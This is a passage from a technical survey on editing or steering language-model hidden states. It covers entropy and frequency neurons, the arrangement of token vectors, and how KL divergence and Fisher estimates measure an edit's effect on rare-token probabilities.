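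These neurons seem to limit the damage from confident mistakes. In one example, GPT-2 Small confidently but wrongly predicted "otherapy" after "Mes", and an entropy neuron made the prediction less confident. The same neuron was active when a 100-token passage appeared twice in a row, which let the model predict the second copy with high confidence. Holding the neuron at its average level from the first copy reduced entropy by up to 70%. The reduction was at most 20% for repeated six-token phrases in ordinary web text. *INTRYGUE* notes that both tests used exact repetition, so they don't establish how the neurons behave when a model has to weigh a document against what it learned in training.

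### Later confirmation and a correction

Baroni and colleagues tested the explanation by replacing every varying divisor in the GPT-2 models with a constant, one at a time, and retraining briefly after each replacement. In the original GPT-2 Medium, fixing the top three entropy neurons at their average activations lowered entropy by more than 3% and changed the loss by only 0.1%. In the version with constant divisors, fixing these neurons changed neither, although they still had the same long output vectors. This is strong evidence that in GPT-2 these neurons work through the divisor.

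The retrained models were also overconfident. Average entropy in GPT-2 Medium fell from 2.86 to 2.53, a drop the researchers think is too large for the loss of these neurons alone to explain. Entropy neurons appear to survive the training that turns a base model into an assistant. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports a high overlap between the entropy neurons in base models and those in their post-trained versions, and concludes that the neurons can't explain the differences in confidence between the two.

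Xu studied the supposed null space of ten Pythia, Llama and Qwen models, defined as the 5% of directions to which the logits respond least. The logits' mean squared response along these directions was still 31–41% of the average over all directions. Xu then replaced each state's component in these directions with its average, while holding the normalisation divisor fixed. This changed the most probable token in 25–48% of documents, compared with 10–29% for random changes of the same length. An edit confined to these directions can therefore change particular tokens' logits directly as well as flatten the prediction.

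Xu also let the model recompute the divisor, then removed the part of each logit change that flattening could explain, which is the part proportional to the original logits. The remaining change still disturbed predictions more than random changes did. This doesn't contradict the GPT-2 results, because Xu's 5% is a wider set of directions than the null space that Stolfo and colleagues studied, and Xu didn't test GPT-2.

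Edits along some directions have almost no direct effect on the logits. Qwen3-8B has two such directions, because its final normalisation multiplies a few coordinates by learned weights close to zero. An edit to one of these coordinates does little except lengthen the hidden state, which makes the normalisation scale down the other coordinates and so flattens the token probabilities.

### Shifts by training frequency

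The token-frequency neurons from the first section change the logits directly. To find them in Pythia 410M, Stolfo and colleagues took the logarithm of each token's frequency in the training data and subtracted the mean, which gave a pattern across the vocabulary. They fixed one neuron at a time at its average activation and restored the part of the logits that follows this pattern. If restoring that part removed much of the neuron's effect on the loss, that effect had come from shifting the logits along the pattern. In GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1B, the pattern accounted for about 60% of the effect of the strongest such neurons.

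The neuron that favours rare tokens also brings predictions closer to the overall token frequencies. Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model otherwise predicts common tokens even more often than they occur. If an edit that resembles this neuron's output adds half a logit for each one-unit drop in the natural logarithm of a token's frequency, a token 10,000 times rarer than another gains 4.6 logits relative to it. This multiplies the ratio of the rarer token's probability to the other's by 100.

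An edit that increases the divisor in GPT-2's final LayerNorm can flatten the prediction and also shift it towards frequent words, because the learned constant that the LayerNorm adds doesn't shrink. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, found that this constant favours frequent words. They averaged each model's predictions over 5,000 texts and measured the KL divergence between the average and the word frequencies. Removing the constant raised the divergence from 0.14 to 0.83 in GPT-2 Small, but only to 0.17 in the two largest GPT-2 models.

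When an edit lengthens the state in GPT-2 Small, the part of the logits that depends on the context shrinks while the bonus for common words stays the same. Common words then become more likely relative to rare ones, and the ranking can change. RMSNorm adds no such bonus, so in models that use it and have no other fixed bonus per token, shrinking the logits leaves the ranking unchanged.

### The route from an earlier layer

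An edit made in an earlier layer reaches the final state by two routes. Each layer adds its output to the hidden state, so the edit itself carries on unchanged. Each later layer also reads the edited state and produces a different output. For a small edit $\delta$, the combined effect on the final state is approximately

$$\Delta h \approx J\,\delta$$

where $J$ is the Jacobian, a table of how fast each coordinate of the final state changes with each coordinate of the earlier one. It depends on the context, so the same edit can favour different tokens in different sentences. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, use this approximation to choose the direction of an edit.

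Editors can predict the effect of an edit they have already chosen without the Jacobian, by running the model on the same text with and without the edit and subtracting the unedited final hidden state from the edited one. The difference is the edit as it reaches the final hidden state, including anything that attention heads carried over from edited earlier tokens. The formula with $c$ applies exactly to this difference. Editors can also use its length to check whether an edit that was short when they added it is still short at the end.

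The approximation can be poor for large changes. Baroni and colleagues swapped hidden states between pairs of prompts that named people in different orders, and compared the resulting changes in GPT-2 Small's logits with first-order predictions. They chose the states between layers because these predictions are known to be inaccurate there. The version of the model with constant divisors had errors of about the same size, which suggests that most of the error comes from other parts of the layers. Swapping a whole state is usually a bigger change than adding a moderate steering vector, so the approximation may be more accurate for real edits.

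### Leaving the usual range of states

One explanation for oversteering, the activation-manifold account, is that normal hidden states lie near a thin, possibly curved region called a manifold. On this account, the later layers become unreliable as an edit moves the state away from the manifold, because they were trained on states near it.

In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how two quantities change with the strength of an edit. They edited layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-IT and layer 14 of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. Each prompt had two matching answers, one expressing the target trait and the other its opposite. They defined "preference" as the log-odds of the first answer against the second, and "utility" as a comparison of the total probability of both answers with that of every other possible text.

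Preference rose roughly in a straight line for weak edits, then levelled off. Utility was highest near zero strength, fell as the edit grew in either direction, and eventually levelled off too. Fitted curves based on the manifold account explained more than 95% of the variation in most settings.

Wang and colleagues assumed the manifold and didn't measure it. They also assumed that the later layers become less reliable farther from it, and chose a convenient formula for the decline. Each fitted curve has eight or nine adjustable numbers, so a close fit to a smooth line is weak evidence for the proposed cause. They cite two other groups that fitted curved surfaces to recorded hidden states in 2026, which comes closer to measuring a manifold.

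Normalisation could explain at least part of the same curves. In many models each layer normalises its input, which limits how large its output can get. As an edit grows, it makes up a growing share of the final state, and the final normalisation holds that state's length constant. The logits should therefore level off whether or not there is a manifold. The utility measure also can't show that rare tokens are the problem, since it falls just as much when the model writes a different but sensible answer.

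### Telling the causes apart

These causes change the logits in different ways. To tell them apart, the editor needs the logits for the same context with and without the edit, and token counts from the training data. If that data isn't public, the editor can use another large corpus instead, as Stolfo and colleagues did with OpenWebText for GPT-2.

| Cause | Change in a token's logit | Ranking of tokens | A common and a rare token that started level |
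|---|---|---|---|
| Flattening | Proportional to its old logit | Stays the same | Stay level |
| Frequency shift | Proportional to the logarithm of its training frequency | Changes | Separate according to frequency |
| Direct push | Depends on its dot product with the edit | Usually changes | Can separate either way |

The last column gives the simplest test. In the milk example, many rare name fragments have about the same logit as "Thursday". If both gain equally on "cup", the likely cause is flattening. If the fragments gain much more than "Thursday" and other common but improbable words, the edit has probably shifted the prediction towards rare tokens. If only fragments of a certain kind rise, such as pieces of source code, a direct push is more likely.

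When several causes act together, the editor can estimate them by fitting this equation across the vocabulary:

$$\ell'_v - \ell_v = a + s\,\ell_v + f \log q_v + e_v$$

Here $q_v$ is the token's training frequency, and $a$ is a shift common to all tokens, which has no effect on the probabilities. A value of $s = -0.1$ means the gaps between logits have narrowed by a tenth. A negative $f$ means rare tokens have gained because they are rare. The remainder $e_v$ is the change specific to each token. Rare tokens usually have low logits as well, so a single context may not separate $s$ from $f$ reliably. Fitting many contexts together, including some in which a rare token is likely, helps separate them.

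If flattening is the cause, sampling at a temperature of $1 + s$ (0.9 when $s = -0.1$) should bring the tail mass back to about its old level. Changing the temperature would not undo a frequency shift or a direct push.

The editor needs a separate test to tell whether the later layers are still responding normally. One option is to halve the edit and check whether the change in the final hidden state also halves. If it doesn't, the first-order approximation no longer holds, and results at one edit strength are a poor guide to results at another. This wouldn't by itself show that the state has left a manifold, because the layers are nonlinear for ordinary states too.

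## Checking how a model's token vectors are arranged

How strongly an edit favours rare tokens depends on where their vectors lie relative to those of common tokens. Someone planning an edit can check this using only the token vectors and each token's count in a large corpus. They first subtract the mean token vector, then compare vector lengths and dot products across frequency bands, look for a direction that correlates with token frequency, and list the tokens whose vectors align most with the planned edit.

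The editor first has to load the matrix that holds the token vectors, because a model also stores input vectors, which it uses to read tokens. Some models use one matrix for both, which is called weight tying. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, note that Qwen3 models tie the two matrices up to 4 billion parameters and separate them from 8 billion. In an untied version of OLMo-1B, the average cosine between a token's input vector and its token vector was 0.012. The best linear mapping from one matrix to the other raised it only to 0.574, so input vectors are a poor substitute for token vectors.

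### Subtracting the mean

Let $\mu$ be the mean of all $V$ token vectors. Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026), in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, start from a simple identity, in which $x$ is the normalised final state:

$$\frac{1}{V}\sum_v \ell_v = \mu \cdot x$$

The mean logit equals the dot product of the mean token vector $\mu$ and the hidden state. Subtracting $\mu$ from every token vector lowers every logit by this amount, so the mean logit becomes zero. The spread of the logits and all the probabilities stay the same.

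They do this to avoid rounding errors. Computers round large numbers more coarsely, so when all of a model's logits drift upwards, rounding can erase small differences between them. If one token has a logit of 128.5 and ten others have 128, the first should get a probability of 14.2%, but it gets 9.1% if its logit is rounded to 128. Such errors can make training diverge. The researchers trained models of 16 to 221 million parameters at seven learning rates and subtracted the mean after every training step. In the largest untied model, the loss exceeded its best value by an average of 0.061 across the learning rates, compared with 0.412 without centring.

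As shown earlier, a component that all token vectors share raises their dot products with each other but doesn't change how a given edit affects token probabilities. A high average dot product alone therefore can't make rare tokens likely, and centring the vectors alone can't prevent an edit from doing so. Centring helps only if the editor then builds the edit from the centred vectors, because that changes the edit.

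In a tied model, subtracting the mean from the stored matrix also changes how the model reads its input, so the editor should subtract it from a copy. The cancellation fails in models that transform logits before the softmax. Gemma 2, for example, replaces each logit $\ell$ with $30\tanh(\ell/30)$ to keep it between −30 and 30. Logits of 20 and 0 are then 17.5 apart, but if a shared component adds 20 to both, they are only 8.6 apart. In such a model, a component that all token vectors share can flatten the predicted distribution.

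### How the shared component arises

In 2019, Gao and colleagues described token vectors as occupying a narrow cone and called this the representation degeneration problem. In 2021, Biś and colleagues showed that most of this narrowness came from a common shift of the vectors away from the origin. The vectors pointed almost evenly in all directions when measured from their mean.

Both groups looked for the cause in the training updates. When the correct next token is $t$, the gradient of the loss moves the vector of token $i$ by an amount proportional to

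$$(\mathbb{1}[i = t] - p_i)\,x$$

where $\mathbb{1}[i=t]$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. The correct token's vector moves towards the state $x$ and every other vector moves away from it. A rare token is almost never the correct one, so nearly all its updates are pushes away from states that belong to other tokens.

Yu, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens*, tested whether rare tokens start the process. They trained a six-layer model on WikiText-103, a corpus of Wikipedia articles, and froze the vectors of the rarest 20% of the vocabulary at their random starting values. They scored isotropy from 0 to 1, where 1 means the vectors spread evenly around the origin. Lower perplexity is better.

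| Training | Isotropy | Perplexity, frequent tokens | Perplexity, rare tokens | Perplexity, all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.293 | 16.58 | 814 | 20.77 |
| Rare vectors frozen | 0.739 | 16.48 | 3,018 | 20.78 |

Freezing the vectors of rare tokens kept those of frequent tokens spread out too. When the researchers unfroze the rare vectors partway through training, the rare group's isotropy dropped steeply, and then the frequent group's dropped as well. The model whose rare vectors stayed frozen was very bad at predicting rare tokens because it never learned their vectors.

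The researchers then blocked parts of the update separately. The harmful part was the push away from states where the correct token was not rare. Perplexity on rare tokens was almost ten times as high with that push active as with it blocked. Their remedy, adaptive gradient gating, multiplies the push by the token's average number of appearances per recent training step, so the rarest tokens receive almost none of it. In a language-modelling test, this cut perplexity on rare tokens from 439 to 75 and left overall perplexity at 15.51. The number of different rare tokens in the generated text rose from 91 to 345, compared with 300 in the human text.

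But the pushes alone don't explain the common shift. The factors $(\mathbb{1}[i=t] - p_i)$ add up to zero across the vocabulary, so the pushes and the pull cancel in the mean. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, point out that plain gradient descent therefore can't move the mean vector. They attribute the shift to Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, which divides each update by the square root of a running average of past squared gradients, called the second moment. They found that a token's second moment is roughly proportional to its frequency. For the same gradient, a token 10,000 times rarer than another would therefore move about 100 times as far. The rare tokens' pushes then outweigh the other updates, which shifts the mean.

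To test this, they gave all tokens the same second moment, the average over the vocabulary. In models of 125 to 760 million parameters, the length of the mean vector fell from 63–82% of the average token vector's length to 1–3%. Training the token vectors with plain gradient descent also kept it at 1–2%. This is strong evidence for the explanation, at least in small models. In models of 1.3 and 2.6 billion parameters, it fell from 40–45% to 3–14%, and was highest in the larger model after its longest training. The researchers suspect that weight tying causes the remaining length, but they didn't test this.

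### The size of the shift in newer models

*Kronecker Embeddings* (Shravan, 2026) measured the average cosine between input vectors in six models. Three of them (SmolLM2-135M, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B) use the same matrix for input and output, so the results also apply to their token vectors. If each token vector is first scaled to length 1, the square root of the average cosine gives the relative length of the mean vector. The last column shows this calculated value for these three models and a measured ratio of lengths for the others.

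| Model | Average cosine | Length of mean relative to a typical vector |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-style, 125M, 20 billion training tokens | – | 0.82 |
| SmolLM2-135M | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| GPT-2-style, 760M, 20 billion training tokens | – | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Llama-style, 2.6B, 210 billion training tokens | – | 0.41 |

The shift still exists, but "narrow cone" is a poor description of the models with a billion parameters or more, since a cosine of 0.13 corresponds to an angle of about 83 degrees. The absolute length of the mean vector can be a misleading measure of anisotropy because it also depends on how long the individual vectors are. Shravan reports that GPT-OSS-120B's mean input vector is about 60 times as long as Llama-3.2-1B's and concludes that GPT-OSS-120B is far more anisotropic, but its average cosine is only 0.05, so its vectors are probably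 just much longer.

Even a modest shared component can dominate an edit that adds many token vectors together. Suppose an editor adds twenty vectors from Llama-3.2-1B, each scaled to length 1, that have nothing in common except the shared component. The shared parts add up to a length of 7.2, while the distinct parts partly cancel and reach only 4.2. About three quarters of the edit's squared length would come from the shared component. If the tokens are related, their distinct parts cancel less and this fraction is smaller.

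If the Adam explanation is right, rare tokens' vectors moved furthest and pulled the mean with them, so they should extend further along $\mu$ than common tokens' vectors do. Adding $\mu$ to the state would then raise the probabilities of rare tokens relative to common ones. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk didn't test this, but anyone editing the state can check it by comparing the average of $w_v \cdot \mu$ for rare and for common tokens.

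### Comparing frequency bands

After centring, the editor sorts the vocabulary by frequency, divides it into perhaps ten bands and computes each band's mean vector. The average rise of rare tokens relative to common ones is then

$$(\mu_{\text{rare}} - \mu_{\text{common}})\cdot u$$

The overall shift cancels here, and the remaining difference between groups affects the probabilities. The spread within a band also matters, because exponentiation amplifies the largest rises most. Suppose the logits in the rare band rise by 2 on average, with a standard deviation of 2, while those of the likely tokens don't change. If the rises follow a normal distribution and the rare tokens started equally likely, the band's odds grow by a factor of $e^{2 + 2^2/2} = e^4 \approx 55$. Without the spread, the factor would be $e^2 \approx 7$.

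Longer token vectors increase that spread, because they typically have larger dot products, positive or negative, with an edit in a random direction. In an earlier example, independent rises with a standard deviation of 3.16 logits multiplied the tokens' probabilities by 148 on average. If the same tokens had centred vectors 20% longer, the factor would be about 1,340.

Several studies found that frequent tokens have shorter vectors. Li, Yi and colleagues (2022), in *Evade the Trap of Mediocrity*, trained a small GPT-2 on short stories and found that the logarithm of word frequency explained 83.5% of the variation in the reciprocal of vector length ($R^2 = 0.835$). They also found that rare tokens cluster, and that the most frequent tenth of tokens are closer to one another than tokens of middling frequency. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*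 (2026) reports that less probable tokens tend to have longer vectors in the original GPT-2. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) cites two earlier studies with the same result.

Rare tokens don't always have longer vectors. Demeter and colleagues said that infrequent words often had shorter vectors in the older networks they studied. In OLMo-1B after 20 billion training tokens, Lopardo and colleagues found that length increased with frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences and then fell. The optimiser also matters. In the Coupled Adam experiments, the correlation between length and frequency was between −0.66 and −0.41 with ordinary Adam, but between 0.69 and 0.87 when all tokens had the same second moment. Ordinary Adam moves rare vectors much further, which could explain the change of sign.

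Most of these measurements include the shared component, which doesn't affect relative logits, and nearly all come from small or old models. Anyone editing a current model such as Gemma 4 should measure the lengths again after centring the token vectors.

### Tokens that can never rank first

A token with a short vector may also never be able to rank first. *Stolen Probability* showed that this is true of any token whose vector lies inside the convex hull of the others, because its logit is always a weighted average of theirs. Centring doesn't change this, because it shifts every vector by the same amount.

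Demeter and colleagues found 6,155 interior words in a network with 50 coordinates per vector, and 2,064 in the same type of network with 200. These are probably undercounts, because in a trial with ten coordinates, where an exact check was possible, their approximate method found 68% of the interior words and almost never misidentified other words as interior. Among words with similarly short vectors in one network, interior words reached an average peak probability of 1.4% and the others 4.1%, so short length does not fully explain the interior words' low probabilities.

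The limit harmed predictions. Mixing in a simple model that counts three-word sequences cut perplexity on interior words in the test text from 646 to 307. But the effect weakened as the number of coordinates grew, and a later exact check found no interior tokens in any of seven language models. That sample is small and predates today's vocabularies of 262,000 tokens. Still, the hull is not a reliable way to keep rare tokens from ranking first after an edit.

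### Finding a direction that tracks frequency

Differences between bands often follow a single direction. Cho, Sakai and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings*, averaged each token's predicted probability over 8,192 passages from Wikipedia. They then fitted a linear formula to predict the logarithm of that average from the token's vector. The adjusted $R^2$ was between 0.86 and 0.89 for GPT-2, GPT-2 XL, Pythia 2.8B and GPT-J. They explain the fit by showing that, if logits don't vary too much between contexts, a token's average log-probability is close to its average logit plus a constant. The average logit is the dot product of the token's vector with the average final state.

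They tested the formula by moving the stored vector of each of ten randomly chosen tokens along the fitted direction, aiming to multiply or divide that token's average probability by factors of up to 20. The actual change typically missed the intended one by a factor of about 1.2 in GPT-2, 1.4 in GPT-J and 1.9 in GPT-2 XL. The other tokens' relative probabilities hardly changed, as expected when only one vector moves. Moving the hidden state along the same direction would instead shift the probabilities of all tokens according to their frequency.

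Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, found such a direction in newer models without running them. Their recipe works as follows:

1. Count tokens in a large corpus, using the model's own tokenizer, and keep the most frequent 70% of the vocabulary.
2. Take the logarithm of each frequency $q_v$ and subtract the average, which gives $g_v$. Subtract the mean from the token vectors too.
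3. Use least squares to find the vector $d$ for which $\tilde w_v \cdot d$ comes closest to $g_v$ across these tokens, where $\tilde w_v$ is the centred token vector.

The fit had an $R^2$ of 0.86–0.92 in Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, 0.77–0.83 in small Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, and 0.75–0.81 in Pythia. In Pythia, the direction appeared within a few thousand training steps. The direction differs between models, so the editor must fit it separately for each one.

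Since $\tilde w_v \cdot d \approx \log q_v$ up to a constant, subtracting $0.16\,d$ from the normalised state multiplies the odds of a token by about 4.4 relative to one 10,000 times as common. Liu and colleagues edited Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct in this way, scaling the state's component along $d$ to 65% of its value at every step. The model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 87.7% to 89.4%. However, they picked the best strength after seeing the results, and only two of the nine models they tried improved significantly. The model always output its most probable token, so the test couldn't measure whether the tail mass had grown.

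An edit at right angles to $d$ can still favour rare tokens. Take four tokens, from most to least frequent, with centred vectors $(4, 1)$, $(0, -1)$, $(-2, -1)$ and $(-2, 1)$ and centred log-frequencies 3, 1, −1 and −3. The fitted direction is $d = (1, -1)$, which reproduces the log-frequencies exactly. The edit $(-1, -1)$ is perpendicular to it, yet it changes the four logits by −5, 1, 3 and 1, so the most frequent token loses and all the others gain. It's therefore safer to measure how the edit's effects on the logits depend on frequency:

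$$f = \frac{\sum_v g_v\,(w_v \cdot u)}{\sum_v g_v^2}$$

This is the slope of the logit changes against log-frequency. It is −1 in the example, so the logit change rises by one on average for each unit decrease in log-frequency. It means the same as the $f$ fitted earlier from logits with and without the edit, but the editor can calculate it without running the model.

Neither number fully describes how the token vectors are arranged. In Qwen 2.5, Mistral and Llama 3.1, *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings* (2026) links frequent tokens to the directions that the unembedding matrix amplifies most and to those it amplifies least. In Llama 3.1 models with at least 8 billion parameters, Liu and colleagues found separate frequency directions for tokens that begin with a space, which are mostly whole words, and tokens that don't, which are mostly fragments. The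 recipe also leaves out the rarest 30% of the vocabulary because their counts are unreliable. Someone editing hidden states worries most about these tokens, and has to check them individually.

### Listing the tokens that align with the edit

The last step is to sort the vocabulary by dot product with the edit and note each token's frequency. Centring doesn't change this order. Sorting by cosine instead would be misleading, because the edit raises a token's logit more if its vector has length 2 and a cosine of 0.3 to the edit than if it has length 1 and a cosine of 0.5.

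Some entries near the top will be harmless. In all six models Shravan examined, the nearest neighbours of a word were mostly the same word with different capitals, spaces or punctuation. For "run" in Llama-3.2-1B, they included "Run" and ".run", but not "running" or "runner". An edit towards "run" will probably raise these variants too, and whoever makes the edit may want to count them as targets.

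Under-trained tokens, which are in the vocabulary but hardly ever occur in the training text, need more attention. Under the update rule above, training almost never pulls such a token's vector towards a hidden state, and it pushes all of these vectors in nearly the same way. The vectors should therefore differ mainly in their random starting values, and the tokens' logits should rise or fall together under an edit. The editor can check this by computing the cosines between the centred vectors of the rare tokens on the list.

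Rare tokens make up most of the vocabulary, so they will make up much of any list. Comparing a list with those from random edits of the same length shows whether it is unusual. Suppose the rarest half of the vocabulary fills 60% of the top 500 places for random edits, but 95% for the planned edit. The planned edit then favours rare tokens for a reason other than chance, and the slope $f$ and the band means help show whether that reason is frequency itself.

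## Measuring how much an edit disturbs the prediction

Running the model on the same text with and without an edit gives two predictions. Several measures reduce the difference between them to a single number, but they weight the tokens differently, so their values for the same edit can differ by a factor of a thousand. As before, $p_v$ and $p'_v$ are the old and new probabilities of token $v$. The change in its logit is $\delta_v$, which equals $w_v \cdot u$ for an edit $u$ added after the final normalisation.

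### Length and logit distance

Length is the easiest measure to compute but, as earlier examples showed, a poor guide to an edit's effect. Entesari and colleagues used several methods to optimise edits on 100 prompts with a 1.2-billion-parameter model, and recorded the edits' combined length and resulting KL divergence (defined below). Compared with edits optimised without any penalty, one method's edits were 5.5 times as long but had only 1.9 times the KL divergence, while another's were 28% shorter and had a 71% lower KL divergence.

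The logit distance measures how far the edit moves the logits:

$$D = \sum_v (\delta_v - \bar\delta)^2$$

Here $\bar\delta$ is the average change over the whole vocabulary, and subtracting it removes any shift common to all tokens. A small logit distance guarantees a small change in the prediction. A bound derived in *Dynamics of Protected State Evolution* (2026) implies that the KL divergence from the original to the edited prediction is at most $D/4$. The same limit holds with the two predictions swapped, so an edit with $D = 0.04$ can't produce a KL divergence above 0.01 in either direction.

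A large logit distance is much less informative. Suppose an edit raises a group of tokens in a 100,000-token vocabulary by 9.2 logits relative to the rest. $D$ is about 2.1 million if the group is half the vocabulary, but only about 850 if it is all but ten tokens. Yet the two groups can start with the same total probability, and if they do, they also end with the same total.

### KL divergence and its Fisher approximation

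KL divergence compares the probabilities themselves, and it has two directions:

$$\text{KL(original, edited)} = \sum_v p_v \ln\frac{p_v}{p'_v}, \qquad \text{KL(edited, original)} = \sum_v p'_v \ln\frac{p'_v}{p_v}$$

KL(original, edited) becomes large when a token that was likely becomes very unlikely. KL(edited, original) becomes large when the edit puts substantial probability on tokens that were very unlikely before. Both are zero if the predictions are identical. The choice between them hardly matters for tiny changes. Zucchet and Linderman (2026) show in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* that the two directions have the same gradient to first order when the predictions are close.

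For such tiny changes there is also a shortcut. The Fisher matrix is the covariance of the token vectors, weighted by the current probabilities:

$$F = \sum_v p_v\,(w_v - \bar w)(w_v - \bar w)^\top, \qquad \bar w = \sum_v p_v w_v$$

Both KL divergences are then approximately $\tfrac12 u^\top F u$, which is half the variance of the logit changes $\delta_v$, with each token weighted by its old probability. The editor can compute $F$ once per context and use it for any number of candidate edits. Park and colleagues point out that when a few tokens hold nearly all the probability, $F$ captures only the differences among those tokens' vectors. In models that cap their logits, such as Gemma 4, the logit changes must be computed after the cap, according to *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (2026).

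Xu rewrites the logit distance and the Fisher term as sums over pairs of tokens, with $V$ the size of the vocabulary:

$$D = \frac1V \sum_{s<t} (\delta_s - \delta_t)^2, \qquad u^\top F u = \sum_{s<t} p_s\,p_t\,(\delta_s - \delta_t)^2$$

The logit distance gives every pair of tokens the same weight, and nearly all pairs consist of improbable tokens. The Fisher estimate weights each pair by the product of the two tokens' probabilities, so it depends almost entirely on the few likely tokens. Suppose "cup" and "glass" each have a probability of 50%, and an edit raises one logit and lowers the other by 0.1 each. The logit distance is 0.02 and the Fisher estimate is 0.005, the most that the $D/4$ bound allows. If the edit makes the same changes to two improbable tokens instead, the logit distance is still 0.02, but the Fisher estimate is almost zero.

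### Small logit changes that alter the prediction

The replacements in the supposed null space, described earlier, were part of Xu's wider test of whether edits that move the logits less also change the prediction less. Xu tested ten models: seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B, and two Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion and 8 billion parameters. Xu ran each model on 1,536 web documents of 128 tokens each, using 512 to compute the average final state and the other 1,024 to measure the effects of edits.

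A singular value decomposition of the unembedding matrix gives a set of perpendicular directions, sorted by how far a step of fixed length along each one moves the logits. Xu divided these directions into twenty bands of equal size. Each edit replaced the state's component in one band with its average. For comparison, Xu made the same kind of edit in eight random subspaces of equal size and rescaled those edits to equal length for each document.

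Edits in the bottom band, the supposed null space, had only 9–29% of the logit distance of the random edits. But in every model, their KL(original, edited) and the increase in loss on the actual next token were several times as large as for the random edits.

To find which bands show this mismatch, Xu computed a "consequence spectrum", which is each band's Fisher estimate per unit of logit distance, divided by the same ratio for random edits. It stayed between about 0.5 and 2 across most bands, then rose steeply over the last few and peaked in the bottom band in every model, at roughly 12 to 38. The rise occurs because the likely tokens differ along these last directions while the vocabulary as a whole varies little. The size of the singular values doesn't cause the rise by itself, because it cancels out of the ratio.

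Individual documents differed widely from these averages. The bottom band's edits had a larger KL than the random ones in only 47–68% of documents, and the worst tenth of documents accounted for at least 63% of the total excess loss. Xu repeated the comparison at earlier positions, on computer code and in two instruction-tuned models. The equal-length result still held in 55 of 56 combinations, failing only for Qwen3-8B at the eighth token of code.

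Xu repeated the comparison at different temperatures, since raising the temperature flattens the predictions. At a temperature of 0.5, the bottom band's KL was 3.6 to 10.4 times that of random edits. At a temperature of 8, it was 0.09 to 0.30 times that of random edits, almost exactly the ratio of the logit distances. When every token has a similar probability, weighting by probability makes no difference, so the two measures agree. The mismatch therefore occurs only when the prediction is concentrated on a few tokens.

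A compression test showed that the logit distance can be a misleading guide to the loss. Xu removed 5, 10 or 20% of the unembedding matrix's directions without retraining. Removing those with the smallest singular values moved the logits less than removing random ones in almost every model, but it increased the loss more in all ten. At 20%, the loss was 0.11 to 1.24 nats (units of natural logarithm) higher than with random removal. Removing the directions with the smallest expected Fisher term instead gave a loss 0.07 to 0.28 nats lower than random removal. A third method, which minimised the logit error on the model's actual states, did better still in most models. The problem is therefore specific to ranking directions by the weights alone, ignoring the states that the model produces.

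The study is strong evidence that barely moving the logits can change the prediction, at least in models of this size. But the effect falls mostly on the leading candidates. Xu split the bottom band's excess KL into three parts. Shifts of probability between the top two tokens and all the others made up 44–64%, shifts between the top two 27–51%, and rearrangement among the others 1–15%. This split doesn't separate the third candidate from the tail, so some rare tokens may have gained probability, but the study doesn't support the idea that small logit changes make rare tokens likely.

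### When the tail rises

The Fisher estimate corrects the logit distance's error about likely tokens but makes the opposite error about improbable ones. *Dynamics of Protected State Evolution* remarks that changes along rare-token directions can carry arbitrarily little KL(original, edited). How little can be calculated for a simple case. Suppose an edit raises the logits of all tail tokens by the same amount $s$ relative to all other tokens. The ratios inside each group stay the same, so only the tail mass before the edit, $T$, and after it, $T'$, matter:

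$$\text{KL(original, edited)} = (1-T)\ln\frac{1-T}{1-T'} + T\ln\frac{T}{T'}$$

$$\text{KL(edited, original)} = (1-T')\ln\frac{1-T'}{1-T} + T'\ln\frac{T'}{T}$$

The Fisher estimate is $\tfrac12\,T(1-T)\,s^2$. The table shows calculated values for a tail mass that starts at one in a million.

| Tail mass after the edit | Rise in logits, $s$ | KL(original, edited) | KL(edited, original) | Fisher estimate |
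|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 4.6 | 0.00009 | 0.00036 | 0.00001 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 0.010 | 0.082 | 0.00004 |
| 10% | 11.6 | 0.105 | 1.06 | 0.00007 |
| 50% | 13.8 | 0.693 | 6.21 | 0.00010 |

If an edit raises the tail's total probability to 1%, a 500-token passage has a 99% chance of containing at least one tail token. The Fisher estimate for that edit is about 240 times smaller than KL(original, edited) and 1,900 times smaller than KL(edited, original). Even when an edit raises the tail's total probability to 50%, the estimate is only 0.0001. The estimate stays small because it multiplies the square of each logit change by the token's original probability, whereas the token's new probability grows exponentially with the logit change.

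The Fisher estimate is accurate only for small rises in a token's logit. In this example, it is within 7% of both KL divergences for a rise of 0.1, but for a rise of 1 it is half of KL(edited, original). It can also be much too large. If two tokens each have a probability of 50% and an edit raises one token's logit by 20, the Fisher estimate is 50, while KL(edited, original) is 0.69. Entesari and colleagues note that the estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound on KL(edited, original).

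KL(edited, original) is most sensitive to newly likely tokens because it weights the logarithm of each token's growth by its new probability. In the 1% row, the tail has grown 10,000-fold, so it contributes $0.01 \times \ln 10{,}000 = 0.092$, and the other tokens subtract 0.010. KL(original, edited) weights the same logarithm by the old probability, which is one in a million for the tail, so nearly all of its 0.010 comes from the likely tokens, each of which has lost 1% of its probability. If the tail had started at one in a trillion and still reached 1%, KL(original, edited) would still be 0.010, but KL(edited, original) would be 0.220.

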